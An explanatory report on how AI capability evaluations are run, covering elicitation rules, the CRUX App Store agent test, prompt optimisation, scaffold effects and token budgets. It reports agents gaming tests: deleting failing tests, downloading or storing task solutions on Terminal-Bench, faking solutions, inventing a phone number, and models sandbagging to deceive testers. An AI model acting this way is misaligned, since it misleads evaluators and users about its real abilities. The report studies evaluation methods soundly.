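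It is hard to keep the final tasks hidden from evaluators while also letting them repair spurious failures on those tasks. Repairing a crash does little harm, because a crash reveals nothing about which setup is better. Deciding that an agent "gave up too early" takes more judgement, and rerunning only the failed tasks gives the agent a second chance to succeed on them by luck. As a safeguard, METR lets a third party read the transcripts and check how the evaluator classified each failure. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a step-by-step guide from academic researchers, requires another safeguard, preregistration, in which evaluators write down their plan before collecting data. If the plan fixed the number of setups and the score to report, readers could check directly for the twenty-setup problem.

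The 2026 document covers automatically graded tests and leaves agents mostly to other guides, so it adds to the 2024 guidelines but doesn't replace them. It also covers sources of error that neither earlier text stressed. Two companies can serve the same model with different limits or in a degraded form, so evaluators should record which company they used. Models sometimes find the answers online or delete the tests they fail, which raises their scores without reflecting greater ability. When evaluators compare models, the network says the grading must be identical for every model, but the prompts may differ if the aim is to see what each can do.

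### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on January 30, 2026, and invited comments until the end of March. The voluntary guide covers defining a test's purpose, running the test, and reporting the results. Its term for elicitation is "performance optimisation". The network took three principles for designing a test from the guide: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use, and the evaluator should control costs. These principles can conflict, because the prompt that gets the best performance from a model may be nothing like what a customer types, and a thorough search for it is expensive. In a comment on the draft, researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to treat reliability as an objective too, arguing that accuracy alone is insufficient.

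The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI, 2025) requires developers who sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art when they test models that could cause large-scale harm. This is meant to reduce the risk that developers underestimate a model or that it deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose. Developers must at least match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model, much as Redwood Research's human-bounding elicitation requires. They must also match the tools and scaffolds that the model will have in ordinary use.

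Under the code, 20 business days is a suitable minimum for most tests. Evaluators should also have access to the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, enough compute for long runs and reruns, and engineers who can find and fix spurious failures, such as bugs and refusals that artificially lower a score. The code lists separating test data from training data as one way to show that a result is sound.

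Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must leave a safety margin for abilities that their tests failed to bring out. Signing is optional, because a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules took effect for new models on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

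Developers had made similar promises before. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists full elicitation among the features that companies' safety policies share, but how much companies publish about it varies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' reports with the EU's requirement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described methods such as repeated attempts, tools and versions of the model trained not to refuse, although OpenAI didn't specify which tests used some of these methods. For Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the entry was "Not Mentioned". Some of those five may have done the work without reporting it, but outsiders can't tell whether their scores are close to the best their models could reach.

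### Open-world evaluations

All these methods depend on having many tasks and, usually, an automatic grader. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, argue for giving up both when the aim is to find the upper limit of what agents can do. Measuring average performance takes a large sample, which is affordable only if each task is short and cheap. To find the best case, evaluators can spend the whole budget on one hard task and help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability they are testing, such as a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep software out.

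An open-world evaluation gives an agent one or a few long tasks, usually in a real setting, allows human intervention, and relies on a close reading of the agent's logs. The line between these evaluations and ordinary benchmarks is loose. For example, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic spent about $20,000 having Claude agents write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. The agents worked in a closed test environment, but Kapoor and colleagues count the project as an open-world evaluation because it was a single long task with human intervention and a qualitative assessment. Repeating it a hundred times would have cost about $2 million.

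Human help can easily go beyond clearing obstacles. The longer essay version, *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, describes a project in which Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a neural network to work as a general-purpose computer. Without help, both agents failed and resorted to shortcuts that only looked like solutions. One of them succeeded with human guidance. The credit for that result belongs to both the agent and the people who guided it, as it does for the web server in the previous section, which an agent finished after someone told it which file to open.

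### The CRUX test

Kapoor and colleagues started a project called CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations) to run such evaluations regularly. In the first, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The team chose an easy app because it wanted to test the steps other than programming: certificates, a privacy policy on a public web page, Apple's forms, and a review by people the agent didn't control.

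The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, with its own virtual Mac and accounts for email, code hosting and Apple's developer service. The team spent about eight hours and $50 on the setup and did two dry runs that stopped before submitting anything to Apple. It also told the agent that this was a test and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it, but that it could freely ask for help with things like CAPTCHAs.

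The agent took about 45 minutes to write a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost only $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the scaffold's default of thirty. Partway through, without being told to, the agent found a cheaper way to check, which cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

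People stepped in five times. Kapoor and colleagues attribute four of these interventions to Apple's rules or to faults in the setup, including security prompts that Apple doesn't let software approve and a crash of the scaffold. The fifth followed the agent's own error, when it couldn't find login details the team had already given it and asked for help. Once someone reminded it, it found a stored access key and carried on. The agent's other error, which appeared only in the logs, was to make up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The team suspects that the warning about unnecessary requests for help may have encouraged this.

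The count of two errors is lenient, since the finished app has a sound switch that does nothing and the picture for its App Store page has visible formatting errors. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that classing the crash as an infrastructure problem was a judgement call. An evaluator measuring what the model can do should treat a scaffold crash as spurious and restart the agent. But a customer who had bought this agent would have found it stopped, so the crash counts as a failure of the deployed system.

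### What one success supports

The test was a single run of a single task, which the researchers chose themselves. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests lack standardisation, that nobody can reproduce them exactly, and that these limitations may never go away completely. They don't use the results to rank models, because two runs of the same agent may differ more than two agents do. They argue that one documented success is enough to show that an agent can do something, and that large samples are necessary only for measuring average performance.

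That defence holds against anyone who thought no agent could get an app through Apple's process, but it leaves the success rate almost unknown. If this was the only full run, and the team would have published a failure just as readily, one success in one attempt rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% level of confidence. Kapoor and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget or over repeated attempts when evaluators can afford it.

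The condition about publishing failures is important. Suppose 20 teams each test an agent once on a task it completes 5% of the time. There is a 64% chance that at least one team sees a success, and that team is the most likely to write about it. This is the same problem as reporting the best of 20 setups, except that readers don't know how many teams tried.

The choice of task also limits the conclusion. Apple's reviewers raised no substantive objections, so the test didn't show how the agent would handle a rejection. A more complicated app might have been rejected. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators state exactly which ability they are testing and what success would imply. They attribute some of the disagreement over the C compiler to the lack of such a statement. The compiler impressed people judging how long agents could work productively but disappointed those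 who wanted a usable compiler. Kapoor and colleagues also publish their logs so that others can check their interpretation.

At $25 a run, repeating everything up to submission a hundred times would have cost only about $2,500 and given a success rate for that part of the task. Only Apple's review would have been hard to repeat, since a hundred test submissions would have burdened the reviewers.

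The team told Apple about its results four weeks before publishing them, because spammers could use agents in the same way. The exact success rate hardly matters for spam, since even an agent that succeeds only one time in ten would get an app through for about $250 on average.

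## The effect of prompts and scaffolds

In the App Store test, most of the $1,000 bill came from checking for Apple's reply every five minutes. That interval was a scaffold setting, and changing a scaffold or a prompt doesn't require access to the model's weights. Software can now automate much of the search for a good prompt. Scaffolds take more effort to build than prompts, and researchers disagree about how much a better one adds. In published comparisons, the same model's success rates in two scaffolds differ by between zero and nearly 30 percentage points.

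### How software finds a prompt

Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for a prompt that scores well on examples. The search needs questions with known answers and a marking rule, m, that gives each answer a mark, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The score of a prompt p on n questions is

score(p) = (1/n) × the sum over the n questions of m(the model's answer under p, the correct answer)

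An optimiser proposes prompts, calculates this score for each one, and keeps the prompt with the highest score.

Suppose a law office has 200 old questions with answers its lawyers trust. An optimiser called BFRS (bootstrap few-shot with random search) first runs the model on 100 of them with a plain prompt. The model gets 40 right, and BFRS saves those 40 questions with the model's own answers. It then picks three at random, adds them to the prompt as worked examples, and scores the new prompt on the other 100 questions. After 16 such picks, it returns the prompt that scored highest. Its score is partly luck, so the office needs a third set of questions to measure the prompt's accuracy.

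Another optimiser, MIPROv2, also rewrites the instructions. A language model writes new candidate instructions based on a summary of the data and the results of earlier attempts. A statistical model then predicts which combinations of instructions and examples will score well, and the optimiser tests those next.

Both optimisers come with DSPy, a free programming framework. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced it, reports that accuracy on school-level arithmetic problems rose from 4–20% to 49–88%, depending on the model. The programs in that test also changed the steps the model followed, so the gain didn't come from prompt wording alone.

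### Optimised prompts on HELM

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is a collection of benchmarks that normally gives every model the same fixed prompts. Its creators chose simple prompts because they wanted developers to build models that don't need "model-specific incantations". But a fixed prompt may suit some models better than others. To measure this effect, *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on seven HELM benchmarks, three general and four medical. It compared HELM's prompts with four alternatives, and did not use the test questions to optimise prompts.

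| Prompt | Average accuracy | Extra tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| HELM's fixed prompt | 60.5% | 0 |
| The same instruction in DSPy's format | 61.4% | 138 |
| The same, with a request to reason step by step | 66.2% | 164 |
| BFRS | 66.5% | 1,741 |
| MIPROv2 | 66.2% | 1,816 |

Nearly all the improvement came from chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The optimisers' prompts were about ten times as long and scored about the same. They helped more in one extra test, where the smallest model, Qwen3 4B, had to follow detailed instructions about the form of its answer. Its accuracy rose from 65.4% to 75.3% with chain of thought and to 78.8% with the optimiser MIPROv2.

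Accuracy was 6 points higher on average with each model's best prompt than with HELM's prompts. This slightly overstates the gain, because Aali and colleagues chose each model's best prompt by its score on the same test questions. The gain was 5.7 points when every model used the chain-of-thought prompt.

The average also depends on which models it includes. *Structured Prompting Enables More Robust Evaluation of Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, covered four frontier models and reported that their scores were 4% too low with fixed prompts and that rankings changed on three of the seven benchmarks. In the current version, the four frontier models still gained about 4 points on average, while the two open models that Aali and colleagues added, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 4B, gained 7.0 and 12.6 points.

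OpenAI's o3 Mini gained the least, 2.3 points. It already reasons before answering, so asking it to do so changes little. Many current models also reason first, so a better prompt probably adds less to their scores on questions like these. Results on the arithmetic problems from the DSPy paper suggest the same. In 2025, all six models already scored 80% or more on them with HELM's fixed prompts, and the best alternative added 0.2 to 11.7 points.

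In the current version, rankings changed on five of the seven benchmarks, but some of these changes are too small to mean much. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard reasoning questions, o3 Mini scored 77.1% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 76.3% with the fixed prompts, while with the best prompts o3 Mini scored 78.4% and Claude 80.6%. Each score has a margin of error of about three points. The change was much larger on MedCalc-Bench, which asks for calculations from patients' notes. Claude's score rose from 21.0% to 35.3%, which erased o3 Mini's 13-point lead. A hospital choosing between the two models on the fixed-prompt scores would have seen a large difference that disappears when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning.

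Optimisation can also make a prompt worse. MIPROv2's prompt lowered Llama 3.3's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 64.7% to 56.5%. The optimiser had only 35 MMLU-Pro questions for building prompts and 35 for scoring them, far fewer than the 200 that suit it. Most of the seven benchmarks also ask for a short or multiple-choice answer, and Aali and colleagues limited every output to fewer than 200 tokens. Their best scores therefore don't show what the models could do if they could reason at greater length.

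### What a scaffold does on each turn

On each turn, a scaffold sends the model its whole input again, including the record of earlier turns, and the model returns text and a request. If the agent in the tool-hire shop example requests a test run, the scaffold checks the request's format, runs the tests on an isolated copy of the project, and stops them if they take too long. It then shortens the output if necessary and adds it to the record. The loop ends when the model marks the job as finished or the agent runs out of turns, time or tokens.

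Scaffolds differ in how they carry out these steps. METR mostly uses two, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model takes one action per turn and reads the result. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, several more rate the proposals, and the scaffold carries out only the highest-rated one. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a loop, but its main agent can start helper agents to search files or plan. Both have much longer prompts than METR's scaffolds, including instructions to keep a to-do list. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, has its own scaffold, Terminus, whose only tool is a terminal window that the model types into. Its designers kept it simple so that it wouldn't favour any one developer's models.

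Because the scaffold sends the whole record again on every turn, small choices about the record strongly affect the number of tokens. Suppose the system prompt, tool descriptions and task take up 5,000 tokens, and each turn adds 2,000 tokens of commands and output. Over 25 turns the model reads

25 × 5,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 24) = 725,000 tokens

If the scaffold shortens each addition to 500 tokens, the total is 275,000. The agent takes the same number of turns but may do worse if the removed text included something it needed.

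### How much the scaffold changes the score

One of the largest reported gaps is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Pimpale and colleagues (2025) reported that it scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high elicitation. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites this result in a short survey of earlier work, and other studies in the survey found smaller or less disruptive effects. Ndzomga (2026) compared 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks and found that changing the scaffold made a model's exact score harder to predict but left the ranking of the models about the same. Gringras (2026) ran 62,808 tests on safety benchmarks and found that scaffolds had little effect as long as the question format didn't change.

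Starace then ran five recent models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark whose questions require an assistant to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. The first scaffold was ReAct, and the second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a full plan without using tools and then carried it out from a fresh prompt. Each combination got three attempts at 139 questions, although some attempts failed to finish. On the harder questions, the best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 points for GPT-5.5 and 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7. The 28-point gap excludes attempts that crashed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models, and counting those as wrong answers reduces it to 14.

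In February 2026, METR found almost no difference between its plain scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, and the scaffolds Claude Code and Codex. It was checking whether the plain scaffolds were holding models back in its measurements of time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds at a set rate. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, then recalculated the time horizons on many random resamples of its results (bootstrapping). Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so it was probably a little worse, though the difference isn't statistically significant.

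In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three free scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, the share of tasks solved differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to about 40 times. Qwen 3.6 Plus used 28,000 tokens per solved task in the Goose scaffold and 1.1 million in OpenCode.

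The token figure may partly reflect a difference in accounting. With 24 of 50 tasks solved, 28,000 tokens per solved task means about 13,500 per attempt. Goose took about 18 turns per attempt, so the model would have read and written only about 750 tokens per turn. That is hard to believe for a scaffold that resends its instructions and record each turn, so Goose may have counted only part of the text. Vats and Golev say that differences in token accounting and the growth of the record from turn to turn are likely causes of the gap.

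A larger test also found bigger effects on token use than on success, but nothing close to 40 times. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, revised a programming benchmark to remove faulty tasks and ran three open-weight models on the new version's 642 tasks in three scaffolds. The mini-swe-agent scaffold has a single command-line tool, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three.

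The share of tasks solved differed between the best and worst scaffolds by 0.9 percentage points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest model. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could not have helped them much.

The official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard also shows modest gaps. In mid-2026 it listed six models in both their developer's own scaffold and the plain Terminus 2, and the benchmark's team did all of these runs itself.

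| Model | Developer's scaffold | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% | 80.4% | +2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Each score on Terminal-Bench's leaderboard has an error margin of 2.0 to 2.9 points. If these margins are 95% intervals, the differences for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3 Pro are probably real, and the other three could be due to chance. If they are standard errors, only the difference for Gemini 3 Pro can be distinguished from chance.

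The gap may be smaller still for newer models. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* page lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in Codex, and Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists it at 87.3% in Terminus 2. Different evaluators ran the two tests, so the match could be a coincidence. The chart for the harder Terminal-Bench 3.0, where the best models solve about 34% of tasks, shows each model with only one scaffold, so readers can't calculate a gap from it.

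### Speed and time limits

Some performance gaps between scaffolds come from time limits. Terminal-Bench gives an agent a fixed amount of time for each task, so a slow agent can fail a task it would have finished with more time. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on version 2.1 ran out of time. With the normal limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher. When the limits were extended to up to 32 times their normal length, most of the GPT-5.4 gap closed and the GPT-5.4 mini gap shrank to 5 points.

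Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed. The choice of scaffold matters a lot when the budget b includes a tight time limit and much less otherwise. A company that lets an agent work overnight loses little by using the slower scaffold, but a programmer waiting for an answer would notice the difference.

This may be one reason METR found no gap. It gave Opus 4.5 eight million tokens per task and GPT-5 sixteen million. When it raised the limit for Claude Code to 32 million, the time horizon barely changed, so its agents were probably not short of tokens.

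### The baseline

A new scaffold looks better when it is compared with a poor one, but METR's two scaffolds are only simple, not poor. METR compared each commercial product with whichever of its own scaffolds seemed to suit the model better in preliminary measurements. People usually check on Codex and Claude Code as they work, but METR ran them without anyone doing so. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. METR thinks that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might make both products moderately better. It didn't test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might work better with Codex.

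Starace's ReAct baseline was at a disadvantage because it had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 therefore combines the effects of the tools and the structure of the loop. The two scaffolds with the same tools helped Opus almost equally, which suggests that the exact structure mattered less than the tools or planning.

Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money. A scaffold that requires a written plan may make up for some of the lost reasoning, much as chain-of-thought prompts on HELM helped models without built-in reasoning. Someone using Opus 4.7 with reasoning on might therefore see a smaller gap.

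Scores reported for the same model can come from different versions of it. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of scaffolds, lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33.6% on SWE-bench Verified with the SWE-agent scaffold, in an entry dated June 2024. Anthropic released a stronger version under the same name that October, and the survey's other entries refer to that version where they specify one. The other entries range from 49.0% to 53.6%. The 33% that Pimpale and colleagues used for low elicitation is close to the June entry. If their 62.2% came from the October version, part of the gap between their two scores comes from a better model rather than better elicitation.

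### Older and newer models

The survey's figures for SWE-bench Verified show the spread shrinking as models improve.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.2% | 38.8% | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | 80.9% | 4.1 |

The lowest score for Opus 4.5 came from mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of code. OpenHands, a much more elaborate scaffold, reached 77.6%. A likely explanation is that newer models can plan their own work, so a scaffold adds less. An older model may need the scaffold to guide it through finding the fault, writing a repair and testing it, in that order.

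These results come from different teams with different settings, so the trend is only suggestive. For example, mini-swe-agent scored 76.8% with Opus 4.5's extended reasoning on and 74.4% with medium reasoning, a difference of more than half the spread in the table. Epoch AI also warns on its *Terminal-Bench* page that some scaffolds set the reasoning level themselves in ways evaluators can't see or correct. A difference between two scaffolds can therefore come from how long the model reasoned.

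The evidence on age is mixed. Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. On the easier questions this held for Anthropic's three models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model gained as much as the weakest. GPT-5.5 had a small gap at both levels.

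### Faulty tasks and tuning to the test

In April 2026, the blog post *Harness Performance on Terminal-Bench* argued that scaffolds matter more than models. Its main evidence was that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code and 81.8% in a scaffold called ForgeCode. Two later findings by the benchmark's team weaken this comparison, but neither gives a corrected figure for the gap.

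In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks, which had tests that didn't match the instructions, time or memory limits that were too tight, or outside software that had changed since release. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most of any combination shown, 12.1 points. Adding that to 58.0% gives about 70%, which would halve the gap if ForgeCode's score stayed the same.

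According to Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, ForgeCode's agent several times downloaded a task's solution from the internet and put it in the notes it wrote for itself at the start of a run. The Terminal-Bench team changed those runs' scores to zero. It also removed two other companies' agents from the leaderboard, one for storing encrypted solutions and one for including each task's tests in its setup.

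Ordinary tuning can raise a scaffold's score on one benchmark without anyone cheating. The blog post describes ForgeCode reordering the fields in its tool descriptions to reduce errors, and requiring a review before the agent submits its work. These changes may help on programming tasks in general, or mostly on the 89 in the benchmark. The only way to find out is to test the scaffold on new tasks, but developers rarely report results on tasks they didn't tune for.

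### Sample size

Small tests can make scaffolds look more different than they are, or hide a real difference. The largest difference Vats and Golev found was 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18. With 642 tasks, Dan and colleagues found a statistically significant gap of 1.7 points between two scaffolds for Kimi K3.

Luck also widens the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, just as it raised the top score of the twenty equally good prompts. If three identical scaffolds each solve half of 50 tasks on average and their luck is independent, the best will beat the worst by an average of about 12 points. The gap will be smaller in practice, but 8 points on 50 tasks is still weak evidence that one scaffold is better, and the gaps of zero in the same test are weak evidence that the other scaffolds are equal.

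## The effect of larger token budgets and repeated attempts

An agent has to stop when its budget runs out, whichever scaffold it uses. GPT-5.4 did better in the Codex scaffold than in Terminus 2, but most of that lead disappeared once both had more time, so a scaffold's apparent advantage can partly reflect a shortage of compute. People can spend extra compute on one longer attempt, which evaluators call serial compute, or on several attempts that each start afresh, which they call parallel compute.

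In a long attempt, the agent keeps what it has learned. If its first repair breaks two tests, it can read the error messages and change the repair. But it also keeps its mistakes, and the record of its work eventually outgrows the model's input limit. The scaffold then replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. A fresh attempt has none of this history.

### When repeated attempts pay off

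If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

The formula applies to one task at a time and can give the wrong result if p is an average over many tasks. A model might score 20% on a benchmark because it has a 20% chance on every task, and ten attempts would then raise its score to 89%. It might also score 20% because it always solves a fifth of the tasks and never solves the others, and then ten attempts would add nothing. If it has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, ten attempts bring it to just under 50%.

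A user benefits from repeated attempts only if she can recognise the right answer, which the user with twenty possible diagnoses could not do, and if the failed attempts do no harm. An agent that emails the wrong invoice to a customer can't undo that by trying again.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, split the result of repeated attempts into two factors:

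final success = (chance that at least one attempt is right) × (chance of choosing a right one when there is one)

Five inexpensive models each wrote three programs for each of 100 contest problems, giving 500 cases. A single attempt solved 419 of them. When the same model read its three programs and picked one, the number fell to 376, mostly because the model often failed to name a choice. Keeping the first program in those cases raised the number to 437. The best method solved 453 by running each program on the sample inputs and outputs printed with the problem and keeping the one that passed the most. It cost 12–49% less than having the model choose.

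Most questions, unlike contest problems, don't come with samples to check answers against. METR (2026) quotes a 2024 study by Brown and colleagues, which found that the share of problems solved by at least one attempt kept growing as the number of attempts increased over four orders of magnitude. But when answers couldn't be checked automatically, the common methods for choosing among them stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

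### UK AISI's test of seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al.), published by UK AISI in June 2026, tests how scores change when the budget grows and little else does. It covers five benchmarks and six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted every task five times under each of two feedback conditions, always in the same ReAct-style scaffold.

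The team also reused data from two cybersecurity tests. One was the institute's 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which ten models attempted with up to 50 million tokens. The other was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens.

Three simple changes let the models use so many tokens. The token caps were 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, the scaffold compacted the record whenever it passed 130,000 tokens, and an agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The attempt ended if the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row.

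In the no-feedback condition, the agent received only the message "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. In the oracle condition, the scaffold reported whether the answer was correct or, on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with partial credit, how many points it earned. An attempt in this condition ended at the first fully correct answer.

McFadyen and colleagues present the results as capability curves, which give the score at every budget up to the cap. For attempt i, let s_i be the final score, which is 1 if any submission was correct and 0 otherwise (on HealthBench, the best submission's score). Let κ_i be the number of tokens the agent had used when it first reached that score. For N attempts, the curve at t tokens is

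Curve(t) = (1/N) × the sum of s_i over the attempts with κ_i ≤ t

Suppose an agent makes five attempts at a task. Three reach a correct answer, after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens, and two never do. The curve of success rate against token budget is at 20% for one million tokens, 40% for five million and 60% for ten million. Each point on it is a lower bound on Best(E, b) at that budget, with E limited to one plain scaffold.

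The lower part of such a curve may understate what agents can do with a small budget. It records what an agent with ten million tokens had achieved after using one million, but an agent that expected to stop at one million might have hurried and achieved more. METR points out that the two measurements agree only if agents ignore how much budget is left, and says it is unclear how much this matters in practice. If it matters a lot, the curves exaggerate the gain from a larger budget.

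### Gains beyond the usual budgets

McFadyen and colleagues estimated how much published scores understate performance by comparing the score at the usual budget with the score at their cap. Where published budgets vary, they used the largest as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in this study | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
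| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench, hard subset (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 |

The two large gains are uncertain because their margins of error are almost as large as the gains. On FrontierMath, 11.7 points amount to about 1.4 of the 12 tasks, and the newer models may have seen some of these public problems in training.

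In July, UK AISI reported a much larger effect on software. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved performance by about 25% on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, where the paper found gains of about 1 point and 0.3 points. (The institute doesn't specify whether 25% means percentage points or a quarter of the lower score.) Both results can be true because the institute started from one million tokens, near the bottom of the published range for both benchmarks, while the paper started from the top. For example, if a model scored 50% at one million tokens, 74% at 7.3 million and 75% at ten million, the institute's method would show a gain of 25 points and the paper's a gain of 1 point.

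For Terminal-Bench, the top of the range, 7.3 million tokens, is high for a usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues derived it from the longest time limit of any task, 3.3 hours, while the median limit is 15 minutes. Many leaderboard runs must stop well short of that many tokens, which fits the finding by Buchanan and colleagues that more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. The performance missing from the leaderboard is probably closer to July's figure than to June's.

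Some scores were still rising when the tests ended. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as flat if it grows by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling of the budget. By this rule, all six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at ten million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million. HealthBench was flat for every model within 16,000 tokens. The rule is very sensitive, though, because 0.3 points on Terminal-Bench is fewer than three of the 860 attempts each model made.

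A higher token cap also doesn't help an agent that stops early. Without feedback, only 6% of the FrontierMath attempts used up their tokens. The rest ended because the agent kept giving the same answer. On Terminal-Bench, 34% of attempts used up their tokens.

### Feedback and who gets the credit

Resubmitting answers helped on every benchmark. From the first submission to the best later point, cumulative success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on Terminal-Bench, 14 on HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Most of the SWE-Bench Pro gain must come within the 16 million tokens that published tests already allow, since later tokens added so little, but those tests usually don't allow a second answer.

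Oracle feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without. It also produced a statistically significant gain on SWE-Bench Pro (16 points with feedback, 13 without), but not on the other three benchmarks.

A model that is told its last answer was wrong can guess again, and on Humanity's Last Exam the agents mostly made many short attempts. The test excluded multiple-choice questions to prevent passing by elimination, but repeated guessing can still find the answer when only a few are plausible. Outside a test, this feedback exists only where a tool such as a proof checker can check answers automatically. A historian who asks a chatbot an exam-style question has no such feedback, so her gain from more tokens is at most the 8.3 points measured without it, rather than the 15.5 measured with it.

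Even 8.3 points is probably too high for her, because the curves credit an attempt if any of its submissions was correct, and without feedback nobody knows which one that was. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, which they consider closer to real use, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. The rate didn't fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct repair kept it. That result is presumably for the last submission, since first submissions did much worse than later ones. In a small pilot, a language model that chose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

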